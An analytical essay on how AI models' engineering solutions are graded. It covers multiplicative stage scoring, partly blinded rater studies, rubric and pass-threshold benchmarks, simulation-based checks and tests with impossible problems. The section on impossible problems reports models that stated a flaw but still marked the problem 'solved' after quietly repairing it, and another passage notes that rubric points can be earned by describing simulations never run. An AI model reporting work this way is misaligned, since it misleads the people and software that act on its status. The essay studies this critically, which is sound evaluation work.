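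Engineering examiners distinguish between kinds of error. The James Watt School of Engineering's *Marking Exam Papers* (2021), which is binding on markers at the University of Glasgow, makes only a small deduction for a minor slip in an otherwise correct solution. Markers must stop marking after a serious conceptual error or any error that changes the nature of the problem. For example, an arithmetical slip might make a system that should oscillate appear to settle without oscillating, and the later working would then be too different to earn marks. SQA has a related exception, and withholds marks if the error makes the remaining stages much simpler.

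EngJudge and the Glasgow rule both give no credit for steps that depend entirely on a critical error. For a small error, the Glasgow rule deducts once, while EngJudge takes 20% off the next stage and everything that follows from it. The Glasgow rule seems better for small errors, because an engineer who gets the area wrong in the example above can replace one number and reuse the rest of the method, whereas one who chooses the wrong physical model has to start again.

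Multiplying stage scores does have one advantage, which is that it reduces the credit for a right answer reached by flawed reasoning. If the solver who swapped width and height in the cantilever problem loses 7 points for the formula, the correct answer of 12.5 mm earns less than the full 10 points because it depends on the formula stage, which scored only 3. An additive rubric would give the answer all 10.

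### From 8.0 to 2.87

Wasiq and colleagues compared EngJudge with a single-pass judge, in which the same Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview read the whole solution and scored all eight stages in one call. They then averaged the stage scores. They tested two models, neither of which is still current. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.0 out of 10 under the single-pass judge and 2.87 under EngJudge, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 5.75 and 1.67.

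Wasiq and colleagues explain the gap in two ways that don't fully agree. Applying the multiplication rule to the single-pass scores lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score only from 8.0 to 7.63. They conclude that the gap comes mainly from EngJudge's detailed penalties, caps and whole-solution checks, because a single-pass judge overlooks errors in plausible text. Elsewhere, they call the multiplication rule the primary source of EngJudge's rigour, based on an ablation (an experiment that removes one component at a time).

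| Version of EngJudge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.87 | 1.67 |
| Without multiplication between stages | 4.12 | 2.48 |
| Without the whole-solution checks | 4.75 | 2.35 |
| Without deductions for missing stages | 2.96 | 2.01 |

Removing the whole-solution checks raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score more than removing the multiplication did. The reverse was true only for Qwen3-VL-8B, and the difference was small.

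Another of the paper's experiments shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell at each step. When the judge marked the stages separately, with all the detailed penalties and caps, the simple average was 7.19. Multiplication between stages lowered it to 5.03, and the whole-solution checks and missing-stage deductions lowered it to 2.87. Separate marking accounts for 0.8 of the 5.1-point drop, and the other two steps for about 2.2 each. Neither of the paper's explanations fits these results well, because the detailed penalties and caps do little by themselves and the multiplication is only one of two large effects.

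Even the 0.8 may not come from marking the stages separately. The prompts for the separate stages describe the judge as "an extremely strict engineering exam grader", while the single-pass prompt describes it as "an expert engineering professor". A fair comparison would describe the judge the same way in both.

Multiplication took 2.2 points off the separately marked stages but only 0.4 off the single-pass scores, probably because the two judges found errors at different stages. In a four-stage chain, scores of 10, 10, 10 and 2 average 8 both before and after multiplication, because nothing depends on the last stage. With scores of 8, 8, 8 and 8, multiplication lowers the average from 8 to 5.9. Multiplication therefore lowers the total much more when a judge takes a few points off the early stages than when it finds fault only at the end.

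Multiplication also changes how the stages compare. Wasiq and colleagues say that Gemini 2.5 Flash does well while setting up a problem and much worse from logical reasoning onwards. After multiplication, the model scores 4.71 for logical reasoning and 4.53 for physical interpretation. Before multiplication, it scores 7.48 and 7.51, slightly above its 7.33 for problem characterization. The apparent drop in these two stages comes from the scoring rule. Algebra is a real weakness, since it is the lowest-scoring stage both before multiplication (4.34) and after it (2.74).

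The choice of grader even changes which subject looks hardest for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Subject | Problems | Single-pass judge | EngJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics | 236 | 9.13 | 3.33 |
| Heat and mass transfer | 96 | 7.70 | 2.01 |
| Dynamics | 171 | 7.56 | 2.85 |
| Fluid mechanics | 93 | 7.40 | 2.34 |
| Mechanics of materials | 100 | 7.22 | 3.25 |

Mechanics of materials is the model's weakest subject under the single-pass judge but its second strongest under EngJudge. Heat and mass transfer moves the other way, from second strongest to weakest. Someone choosing which subject to improve would therefore pick a different one depending on the judge, even though the model's work is the same.

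Multiplication also magnifies differences between judges. If a judge takes 4 points off each stage of the four-stage chain instead of 2, the simple average falls from 8 to 6, but the adjusted average falls from 5.9 to 3.3. Wasiq and colleagues repeated the grading with another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as the judge. In a single pass it graded more generously than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash 8.86, but under EngJudge's rules it gave the same model only 0.95, a third of the other judge's score. Both judges ranked the two tested models in the same order under every scoring method, though this was an easy test because the models differ so much in strength.

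### Raters who saw the automatic score

The better score, 8.0 or 2.87, is the one closer to what an expert would have given. Wasiq and colleagues asked nine engineering students to each assess EngJudge's marking of four problems. They report a correlation of 0.975 between EngJudge and the students and a mean absolute error of 0.67 on the 10-point scale, which would be remarkable agreement.

The main text calls the study blinded, but the appendix describes a procedure that was only partly blinded. For each stage, the students first said whether the model's work was correct, without seeing EngJudge's assessment. They then saw EngJudge's score and its reasons, and rated the score on a five-point scale from "much too low" to "much too high". The students did not give scores of their own. The researchers calculated them by adding 2 to EngJudge's score for "much too low" and 1 for "slightly too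 low", subtracting 1 for "slightly too high" and 2 for "much too high", and leaving it unchanged for "about right".

A "human" score could therefore never differ from EngJudge's by more than 2 points, so the mean absolute error could not exceed 2, whatever the students thought. For example, a student who thought a stage deserved 8 when EngJudge had given it 3 could only answer "much too low", which was recorded as a 5.

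The correlation was also bound to be high. Suppose EngJudge's scores are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the students pick one of the five answers at random. The correlation between EngJudge's scores and these "human" scores would still be about 0.92, with a mean absolute error of about 1.05. If every student always answered "much too low", the correlation would be 0.99. The reported 0.975 is therefore almost no evidence that the students would have given similar scores. The share of scores they accepted is more informative. They chose "about right" for 49% of the 393 scores they rated and wanted to change the rest.

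Seeing the score first probably made the students more likely to accept it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label quotations by theme, some with GPT-4's suggestions and some without. GPT-4's own labels had an F1 score (a measure of overlap on which 1 is a perfect match) of 0.47 against the majority labels of people who worked unaided and 0.79 against those of people who saw its suggestions. Engineering students with a reference solution may be harder to sway than crowdworkers doing a subjective task.

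However, Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade from an AI system than from another teacher. This is the kind of error one would most want the students to catch in EngJudge.

Graders may accept a score that is very different from the one they would have given themselves. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators scored model answers before seeing the automatic scores. On the ten assignments that all three judged, the rank correlation between their scores and the automatic ones was only 0.54. But when they saw the automatic scores, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable.

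Researchers show raters the automatic score partly to save effort. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly-detection assistants, acknowledges that blind scoring minimises the automatic score's influence on raters, but used agree/disagree ratings because five separate scores per answer would have been too laborious. That justification is weaker for EngJudge, because the students had to judge the correctness of every stage anyway. Their judgements at that point were independent of EngJudge's score, but the published correlation doesn't use them. Comparing them with EngJudge's penalties would have been a better test.

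The students also preferred the score with multiplication to a simple average in two thirds of cases. Wasiq and colleagues take this as strong support for reducing the credit for later stages when earlier ones contain errors. But nine students with four problems each made at most 36 comparisons, and a two-thirds majority in so few could arise by chance even if students in general had only a slight preference or none. The students also chose between only two options, so the result doesn't show whether they would have preferred the Glasgow rule to both.

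Blind marking can also produce a high correlation. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) marked 20 handwritten computer graphics exams without seeing the marks given by Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.97, about the same as EngJudge's, although nothing in the design kept the marks close together. The mean absolute error was 0.85 marks out of 20, and Claude was on average 0.68 marks more generous. AlGhamdi could detect that generosity because every paper had an independent mark. EngJudge's average is 5 points below the single-pass judge's, but it isn't possible to tell from the published ratings how much of that difference is excessive harshness.

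## Open-ended problems scored by rubric, threshold or simulation

Wasiq and colleagues could compare each final answer with a reference value, but many engineering problems have no such value. Suppose the cantilever problem asks for a 1 m steel bar that sags less than 5 mm under the 100 N load. A bar 26 mm square sags 4.4 mm, and a bar 20 mm wide and 30 mm high sags 3.7 mm. Both are correct, as are many others. A grader who accepts only dimensions close to those in a reference solution would reject correct designs.

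Because the requirement is a number, the grader can calculate the sag and compare it with the requirement. If the problem instead asks for a sensible balance between stiffness, weight and cost, this check no longer works, and someone has to decide what a good answer contains and write it into a rubric.

### Rubrics drafted by a language model

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built Level 3, the hardest part of *EngiBench*, from 43 open-ended problems set in mathematical modelling contests between 2010 and 2024. They started with nearly 1,000 contest questions, kept only those with an official scoring standard, and left out those that depend on complicated diagrams or large tables.

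Contest organisers had written these standards for their own judges. Zhou and colleagues gave a language model each problem with its standard and asked for a draft rubric, with up to 10 points for each of four capabilities:

- information extraction: finding the relevant variables and constraints in a long description
- domain-specific reasoning: applying engineering principles and rules of thumb
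- multi-objective decision-making: justifying trade-offs, for example between cost and safety
- uncertainty handling: allowing for incomplete or variable data

Two reviewers with engineering backgrounds independently checked each draft. When they disagreed, first-prize winners of national or international modelling contests decided.

In one of the problems, eight people pull on ropes attached to a drum and use it to bounce a ball. If they pull with different forces or at different times, the drum tilts. Given a table of forces and starting times, the solver has to calculate the tilt after 0.1 seconds. The table below shows how one language model's solution scored.

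| Capability | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | Sources of error | 5 of 6 |
| Information extraction | Simplification of the physical model | 2.5 of 4 |
| Multi-objective decision-making | Relationship between force and tilt | 4.5 of 6 |
| Multi-objective decision-making | Computational efficiency | 2 of 4 |
| Uncertainty handling | Error propagation | 2 of 4 |
| Uncertainty handling | Numerical simulation and estimation | 0 of 4 |
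| Domain-specific reasoning | Three-dimensional mechanics | 2.5 of 6 |
| Domain-specific reasoning | Optimisation strategy | 3 of 4 |

The four capabilities score 7.5, 6.5, 2 and 5.5, for an average of 5.4 out of 10. The uncertainty criteria add up to only 8 points, presumably because the judge treated another criterion, methodological clarity, as not applicable.

The tilt has a definite value once the solver has chosen a model of the drum, but no criterion requires the solution to get it right. The judge's comments also miss an error in the physics, twice calling the wrong formula correct. The solution used ½mr² for the drum's moment of inertia, which measures how strongly an object resists turning. That formula is for a solid cylinder spinning about its own axis like a wheel, but a tilting drum turns about a horizontal line through its middle. For a solid cylinder of height h, the moment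 of inertia about that line is m(3r² + h²)/12. If the height equals the radius, this is mr²/3, so the solution underestimates the tilt by a third. A hollow drum resists tilting more, so ½mr² might be close for a real one, but the solution assumed a uniform cylinder.

Another published rubric may contain a criterion from the wrong problem. The solver has to plan how weather stations exchange data, but the judge took off 4 points for ignoring idle time and "rental loss". The paper's summary of the problem doesn't mention renting anything. The criterion would fit the benchmark's sheep-farm problem, in which an empty pen costs 1 unit a day and a missing pen costs 3. If it did come from that problem's rubric, both reviewers missed the error.

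The sheep-farm problem also has the best published score, 9.5 out of 10. The solver must schedule breeding when conception, pregnancy and litter size are all uncertain. Many of the passages that earned points are instructions, such as "simulate losses across all scenarios". The judge also gives credit for a table of results, but the paper doesn't include any numbers from it. A solver could apparently earn many of these points by describing a good simulation without running it.

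GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score every solution, and human annotators review and adjust the average of the two scores. The 16 models tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. GPT-4.1 scored highest with 7.11, compared with a human baseline of 8.73. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 6.66, and Mixtral 8x7B came last with 3.20.

That baseline comes from award-winning contest entries, which judges chose for doing well on the same official standards that the rubrics are based on. Strong students who solved reworded versions of the problems averaged 8.74, so the figure describes very good contestants rather than typical engineers.

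The model judges' averages are close to those of people who scored without them. The averages for GPT-4.1, for example, are 7.05 and 7.21. But Zhou and colleagues don't report agreement on individual solutions, and the EPFL study found that averages can match even when individual grades differ.

### How a pass threshold changes the result

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses expert rubrics, but turns the points into a pass or a fail. Its Research set has 60 published problems in physics, chemistry and biology, each meant to take a researcher at least three to five hours. Every problem has a 10-point rubric of specific conditions, such as writing down a particular equation. Most conditions earn all or none of their points, although one published rubric also gives half points. GPT-5 adds up the points, and a solution passes with 7 or more.

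Two models can have the same average and very different pass rates. In this invented example, each model solves ten problems.

| Model | Scores | Average | Pass rate at 7 points | Pass rate at 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 on all ten problems | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 8 on six problems, 3 on four | 6 | 60% | 60% |

Model B looks far better than model A with a threshold of 7, but worse with a threshold of 6. An engineer who needs finished solutions would probably choose B, while one who plans to correct every solution might prefer A. If model A gained one point on every problem, its pass rate at 7 would rise from 0% to 100%, and anyone who saw only the pass rate would think the model had improved greatly.

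The threshold also makes small marking errors matter more for some models than others. If the judge gives one point too many on two of the ten problems and one point too few on another two, both averages stay at 6. Model A's pass rate rises to 20%, but model B's doesn't change, because an 8 that loses a point still passes and a 3 that gains one still fails. Wang and colleagues asked problem writers to keep the difference between human and model grading within half a point. That is good agreement, but a half-point difference is enough to turn a 6.5 into a pass.

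In OpenAI's first results, released in December 2025, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 tied for first place on the Research set with 25%. On a separate set of short-answer olympiad problems, GPT-5.2 scored 77%. More reasoning effort raised its Research score from 18% to 25%. The pass rate doesn't show how the other 75% of solutions failed, and a solution with 6.5 points counts the same as one with none. The paper mentions average points and other thresholds as options for future work.

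The score also depends on how they chose the problems. Writers tested drafts on OpenAI's internal models, and discarded or substantially changed any problem on which a model scored highly. The 25% is therefore a poor guide to how often these models would solve a typical research problem, and Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, expect the selection to disadvantage their own models. They ran each model 30 times on each problem, which reduces the effect of chance variation between runs, but the choice of problems still adds uncertainty. If the 60 problems were a random sample from a larger pool, a 25% pass rate could be off by up to about 11 points either way.

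Wang and colleagues expect the Research set to have a lower "noise ceiling" than the olympiad set, meaning that grading errors would keep even a perfect solver further below 100%. If a judge wrongly failed one good solution in ten, a perfect solver could expect to score only 90%. They also acknowledge that grading with a rubric is less objective than checking a number and depends on the judge's abilities. There is no human baseline, so it isn't known how many specialists would reach 7 points.

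The writers were supposed to make rubric items independent, but this is difficult in a derivation. In one physics problem about waves in a magnetised plasma, a 1-point item requires a general formula for the wave frequency, and two more 1-point items require formulas that follow from it in special cases. A solution with a sign error in the general formula can therefore lose all 3 points, which leaves it with 7 out of 10. If it loses another half point anywhere, it fails. A grader who allowed for error carried forward would deduct only 1 point for the sign error, so the same solution would pass with 8.5.

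The success rates on the MIT problems depend on a pass threshold in the same way.

### Running the design

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 tasks in nine areas, including robotics, control systems and circuit design. The model enters its reasoning in one field and its design in others. A program reads only the design and checks it against the requirements, usually by running a simulation. A design passes if it meets all the requirements. It also gets a score out of 100, with partial credit.

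In one task, steam heats a stirred tank, and the solver has to design a controller that adjusts the steam valve to keep the temperature steady. After a sudden change in the valve setting, nothing happens for a delay θ. The temperature then approaches its new value exponentially, with time constant τ. It covers 28.3% of the change by 23 seconds and 63.2% by 36 seconds. An exponential covers 28.3% of its change in a third of a time constant and 63.2% in a full one, so

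θ + τ/3 = 23 and θ + τ = 36,

which gives τ = 19.5 s and θ = 16.5 s.

A common choice is a proportional–integral controller, which sets the valve to K times the present temperature error plus K/τ times the error accumulated so far. This cancels the tank's slow exponential response, so only the delay limits how strongly the controller can react. With x = Kθ/τ, the gain margin, the factor by which K could grow before the temperature oscillated out of control, is π/(2x). The phase margin, a measure of how much extra lag the system can tolerate, is 90° − 57.3°x.

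Choosing x = 0.5 gives K = 0.59. The next table compares this design with one with double the gain. Overshoot is how far the temperature rises above its target, and settling time is how long it takes to come within 2% of the target and stay there.

| Requirement | K = 0.59 | K = 1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain margin at least 7 dB | 9.9 dB | 3.9 dB |
| Phase margin at least 60° | 61° | 33° |
| Overshoot at most 10% | 4% | 50% |
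| Settling time at most 150 s | 100 s | about 210 s |

The simulation would catch an error that doubled K, however convincing the accompanying text. It would also accept a different kind of controller that met the four requirements, even if the task's author had never thought of it.

Testing a design can't catch a false justification for it. Suppose a solver claims that integral action, the controller's response to accumulated error, makes the system more stable, and submits a design with K = 0.59. The design passes, but the claim is false because integral action adds lag. An engineer who believed the claim might later strengthen the integral action to make the tank steadier, which would make it less steady.

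A simulation also doesn't show why a design failed. Guo and colleagues read failed responses from three models and labelled the errors by hand. Missing domain knowledge and violated constraints made up more than half of the errors, and arithmetic mistakes made up at most 9%. At least one of their published explanations is wrong. In another control task, o4-mini simplified its controller from (17.96s + 17.04)/(3.3166s) to (5.414s + 5.137)/s. They say that this changed the controller's gain, but o4-mini only divided the numerator and denominator by the same number, so the two versions would behave identically in a simulator.

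The simulation has its own assumptions. One task asks for the gear ratio, wheel diameter, battery capacity and mass of a robot that can reach 3 m/s, climb a 10° slope and cruise at 2.5 m/s for 30 minutes. Its motor supplies 0.3 N·m of torque at 4,000 revolutions per minute. o4-mini chose a gear ratio of 8, wheels 150 mm across, a 10 Wh battery and a mass of 15 kg. This robot would reach 3.9 m/s and use less than 4 Wh while cruising. Climbing the slope requires 2.08 N·m at the wheels, and the motor and gears supply 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 N·m. The design seems to meet all three requirements, but Guo and colleagues report that it doesn't.

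The explanation may be the motor's efficiency, which the task gives as 80%. If the program applies this to the torque as well as to the energy use, only 1.92 N·m reaches the wheels and the robot can't climb the slope. The task doesn't say whether the efficiency applies to the torque. A 13 kg robot needs only 1.80 N·m and would pass either way. So a simulation can accept a design that nobody foresaw and still reject one based on a defensible assumption, just as a final-answer check would reject 13.9 mm for the cantilever.

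A bad design can also pass a simulation if the requirements are incomplete. A 1 kg robot with a 1,000 Wh battery would meet the three stated requirements, although a lithium-ion battery of that capacity weighs around 5 kg.

For some tasks, the program does not receive a design. In one, the solver must arrange material in a cracked plate to minimize the highest stress, but the answer fields cover only that stress, the fraction of the area filled, and whether the layout is symmetric. The program cannot simulate the design without the layout, so this is closer to final-answer scoring.

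OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34.4% of its runs. After ten rounds of feedback from the evaluation, its pass rate was almost 60% on a subset of 71 tasks. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

On the benchmark's digital hardware design problems, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had similar average scores (41.7 and 39.7 points) but different pass rates (10% and 26% of runs). In analog circuit design, every model had a pass rate of 0%, but average scores ranged from 7 to 31. The pass rate alone doesn't show that some models came closer to a working circuit than others.

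### Solutions that the rubric's authors did not foresee

A rubric based on known good solutions can reward a new approach only if its criteria describe what the solution must achieve rather than name the method. The drum solution scored 0 out of 4 for numerical simulation because it had no Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. But a solver can calculate the effect of a late pull directly. Under a constant pull, the tilt grows with the square of the time, so after 0.1 seconds, someone who starts 0.01 seconds late contributes (0.09/0.1)² = 81% as much tilt as someone who starts on time. For small errors in force and timing, such calculations give much the same information as a thousand random trials.

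If the judge insisted on Monte Carlo, this solver would lose 4 points on one of the four capabilities, and so 1 point overall, when GPT-4.1 was only 1.6 points behind the human baseline. The weather-station rubric goes further and reserves 5 points for mixed-integer programming, a method for optimising whole-number quantities. The published solution was poor for other reasons, but a careful solver could find the largest workable number of units by trying two, three, four and so on. Contest winners probably know which methods judges expect, and this may account for part of their lead.

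Wang and colleagues tell their judge to follow the rubric even if the answer seems correct and the rubric wrong. This makes grading more consistent, but the judge can't give credit for a sound alternative that the rubric leaves out. One chemistry problem is to explain how a polymer loses hydrogen under surprisingly mild conditions. The rubric gives 1 point for proposing that two of the reagents form a particular complex and another for explaining how that complex starts the reaction. A chemist who proposed a different plausible mechanism could lose both points.

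That chemist could still pass with 8 points, because a threshold of 7 leaves some room for approaches the rubric doesn't cover. It also lets solutions pass with real errors, such as the wrong governing equation in the thermal-protection benchmark. Raising the threshold would fail more of these flawed solutions, but also more good ones that use approaches the rubric doesn't cover.

Rewriting the criteria is a better remedy. The drum rubric could give credit for any sound calculation of how much a late pull changes the tilt. Experts could also reread a sample of failed solutions to see how many were sound. None of these three benchmarks reports this number, and the rejected robot suggests that even grading by simulation needs this check.

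## Impossible problems and wrong answer keys

Most of the graders described so far assumed that the problem had a solution and that the reference solution was right. Suppose the load on the cantilever is 600 N instead of 100 N. The formula PL³/3EI still gives a deflection, 75 mm. But if the steel yields at 250 MPa, the bar yields through its whole depth at the wall and folds at about 500 N. A solver who points this out is right, but a grader whose reference solution ends in 75 mm would mark the solver wrong.

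### Thirty pairs of problems

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is valid. The other differs in a single given value or assumption, which makes it physically impossible. There are six pairs from each of five families, and the impossible versions describe:

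- a two-span steel beam under more load than it can carry
- a beam on a bed that pushes but never pulls, with a gauge reading that contradicts the mechanics
- a curved strip that is supposed to snap through like a switch but is too flat to snap
- a turbine disk spinning faster than its burst speed
- a disk shrunk onto a shaft and described as still tight after a spin test that has loosened it

Yang and Wang solved every problem with two different numerical methods and kept it only if the two agreed to one part in a million on every graded number. They also used OpenSees, a separate program for simulating structures, to check three of the five problem families, including all the impossible versions in those families. They discarded any problem in which another reading of the wording would change an answer by more than a third of the tolerance. The MIT ruler problem would fail that test, because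 its defensible buckling loads differ by a factor of up to sixteen.

The two methods solve the same equations, so their agreement rules out calculation errors but is little evidence that the equations suit the object. OpenSees partly checks this. It used a more exact description of the geometry for the curved strip, where Yang and Wang accepted differences of up to 3%.

The models were not told that a problem might be flawed. Every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and software counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it omitted a required answer.

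### The beam and the gauge

In one pair, a steel beam 7.8 m long rests on an elastic foundation but is not attached to it. It carries 130 kN at 3.7 m from its left end and 510 kN at 6.2 m. The solver must find, among other things, which ends lift off and by how much.

Treating the beam as rigid gives a quick estimate. The loads add up to 640 kN, acting at (130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2)/640 = 5.69 m from the left end, 1.79 m to the right of the middle. If a rigid beam touched the bed everywhere, the pressure would vary linearly along its length. It would reach zero at the left end once the load acted a sixth of the length, or 1.3 m, from the middle. At 1.79 m the bed would have to pull the left end down, which it can't do, so the end lifts.

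The pressure then forms a triangle, whose resultant lies a third of the contact length from the right end. The contact length is therefore 3 × (7.8 − 5.69) = 6.3 m, and about 1.5 m of the beam lifts off the bed. With the stated bed stiffness, the left end rises 1.6 mm. A real beam also bends, and Yang and Wang's solvers give a lifted length of 2.15 m and an end rise of 3.49 mm.

In the valid version, a dial gauge at the left end reads 3.49 mm up. The impossible version changes only that reading, to 2.84 mm down. Four models each handled the impossible version differently.

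| Model | Status | Treatment of the gauge reading | Numbers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | cannot solve | contradicts the calculated rise of about 3.49 mm | none |
| Fable 5.1 | solved | inconsistent with the mechanics, so set aside | the lift-off solution |
| Sonnet 5 | solved | "directly confirms the left end remains in contact" | a solution with full contact |
| Haiku 4.5 | solved | accepted as the movement of the end | a solution built on the reading |

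Sonnet 5 correctly reasoned that a lifted end could not show a downward reading, but it drew the wrong conclusion because it relied on the gauge rather than the loads.

Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they received between them. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 the model then solved a corrected problem and reported "solved". The twelfth, from Opus 5, gave a bending moment that was impossible for the problem's two-span beam.

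Two AI raters made these classifications and no human expert checked them, but the returned numbers match the solutions of the corrected problems. Eight of the 11 replies are about the gauge, where ignoring one reading is an obvious fix, so the pattern may be less common in other kinds of problem. Not all recent models show it, since GPT-6-Astra and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30.

### Marking a reply that repairs the problem

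If the answer key is "no solution", final-answer scoring gives Fable 5.1 and Haiku 4.5 the same zero. An engineer reading both replies would find one useful and the other dangerous. Software that reads only the status would forward both sets of numbers as valid results. In five of the 11 repaired replies, the model mentioned the repair only in prose, outside the fields that software would read.

A rubric can separate the two by giving, for example, 4 points for stating the contradiction, 3 for a calculation that supports it and 3 for a status that matches. GPT-6-Astra then gets 10, Fable 5.1 gets 7 and the other two get 0. With a pass threshold of 7, Fable 5.1 passes, which seems right if a person will read the whole reply. If software will act on the status, the expert could cap the score at 6 for replies without a correct status, as some of the rubrics for software changes do, and Fable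 5.1 would fail.

It's less clear whether the repaired numbers should earn any credit. Fable 5.1 assumed that the gauge was wrong, but on a real site the gauge might be right and the description of the loads wrong. If someone had measured the load positions from the wrong end, for instance, the left end would go down. The best reply would give the lift-off solution on the condition that the gauge is faulty, and ask for the reading and the load positions to be checked. Patera and Abeyaratne similarly wanted to reward solvers who point out that the ruler problem is ambiguous.

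Some impossible problems can't be repaired. For example, a disk that has burst has no stress to calculate. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the replies in which it failed to reject the problem, but in five of these it gave numbers for the impossible state anyway. Such a reply deserves the points for noticing the flaw but shouldn't get credit for error carried forward, because the later steps don't describe anything that could exist.

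### Solving and rejecting

The models also attempted a separate set of 25 valid problems from the same families. GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, a difference that could easily be chance. But GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems, while Opus 4.8 rejected only 7. A benchmark with only valid problems would not have shown this gap.

The number of impossible problems a model rejects means little without the number of valid problems it rejects. GPT-5.5 rejected only one valid problem and named the planted flaw in 26 of its 28 rejections, so it was not just giving up on hard problems. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Its balanced accuracy is 0.43, below the 0.5 that a model would get by answering "solved" every time.

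Part of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 comes from how they report the flaws they detect. Counting every reply that states the flaw, whatever the reply's status, gives scores of 26 for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Opus 4.8.

Yang and Wang then reran four Anthropic models with two versions of the status field. One offered "cannot solve", as before. The other offered "flawed" and asked the model to choose a type of defect from a list and give a reason.

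| Model | Impossible problems rejected: "cannot solve" | Impossible problems rejected: "flawed" | Valid problems solved: "cannot solve" | Valid problems solved: "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

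A usage limit cut Sonnet 5's run short, and six of its 16 calls on impossible problems with the original field ended without a reply.

The increases in rejection for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are far too large to be chance. The word "flawed" may not explain all of the increase, because the model could also see what to look for from the list, which included missing, contradictory and physically impossible data. Three models solved fewer valid problems with the new field. None of these falls is statistically significant individually, since even five changes in the same direction happen by chance about one time in sixteen. But a benchmark that tested only impossible problems would not have detected this possible drop in performance on valid ones.

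With the new field, Opus 5 both solved the valid version and rejected the impossible one in 30 pairs, up from 12. Opus 4.8 rose from 8 pairs to 19, and Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26 to 25.

Opus 5's score of 12 is odd, because it rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs with the same prompt. Anthropic may have changed the model it was serving, or the model may vary more than three runs can show. Yang and Wang can't tell which. The repeat did not reproduce their earlier finding that Opus 5 rejected many more impossible problems than Opus 4.8.

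### A right force from a wrong shape

The curved-strip family also contains a right answer reached by flawed reasoning. The strip is a shallow arch in the shape of one cosine wave, clamped at both ends. A force pushes down on its midpoint until the arch loses stability and snaps through. The solver must find this critical force and several other quantities, including the bending moment at the clamps.

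A textbook shortcut assumes that the strip keeps its cosine shape as it flattens, so only its height changes. In Yang and Wang's worked example, the shortcut came within 0.3% of the critical force but was off by 68% on the clamp moment.

A straight beam, clamped at both ends with a load P in the middle, shows how this can happen. The exact deflection at the middle is PL³/192EI, and the exact moment at each clamp is PL/8. Now assume that the beam bends into a cosine of height a, so that the deflection at x is (a/2)(1 − cos(2πx/L)). The bending energy is then π⁴EIa²/L³. Setting its rate of change with a equal to P gives

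a = PL³/(2π⁴EI) = PL³/194.8EI,

which is only 1.4% too small. The moment at the clamp is EI times the curvature there:

2π²EIa/L² = PL/π² = 0.101PL.

The exact value is 0.125PL, so the moment is 19% too small. The cosine gets the overall shape nearly right, and the deflection depends on that shape. But the moment depends on the curvature at one point, where the shorter waves that the cosine leaves out matter much more, because a wave a third as long has nine times the curvature for the same height.

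If a benchmark required only the critical force, to within 1%, an answer from the shortcut would pass. Requiring the clamp moment as well exposes the shortcut without anyone reading the derivation. Yang and Wang kept a problem only if every shortcut they had listed gave at least one requested number that was off by more than 10%. Models do take this shortcut; four of Sonnet 5's wrong answers on the valid problems match it.

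The second quantity has to be one that the flawed method gets wrong. For the solver who swapped width and height in the cantilever problem, asking for the highest stress would not reveal the swap, because a square bar gives 75 MPa either way. Adding a second bar, 20 mm wide and 40 mm high, would reveal it.

### When the expert is wrong

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with answers supplied by experts. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less. With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong (the paper doesn't say how many), but the team rechecked those answers with the experts who had written the problems and found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with the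 model's.

After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so the team changed the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had used. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra mistakenly rejected two solvable problems as impossible.

Errors like these matter more as models improve, because correct answers make up a larger share of those marked wrong. Suppose that 90% of the answers in a key are right, that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, and that two wrong answers never match. On 100 problems, a model that gets 50 right will be marked wrong on 55, and only 5 of those 55 answers will be correct. A model that gets 98 right will be marked wrong on about 12, and about 10 of those answers will be correct.

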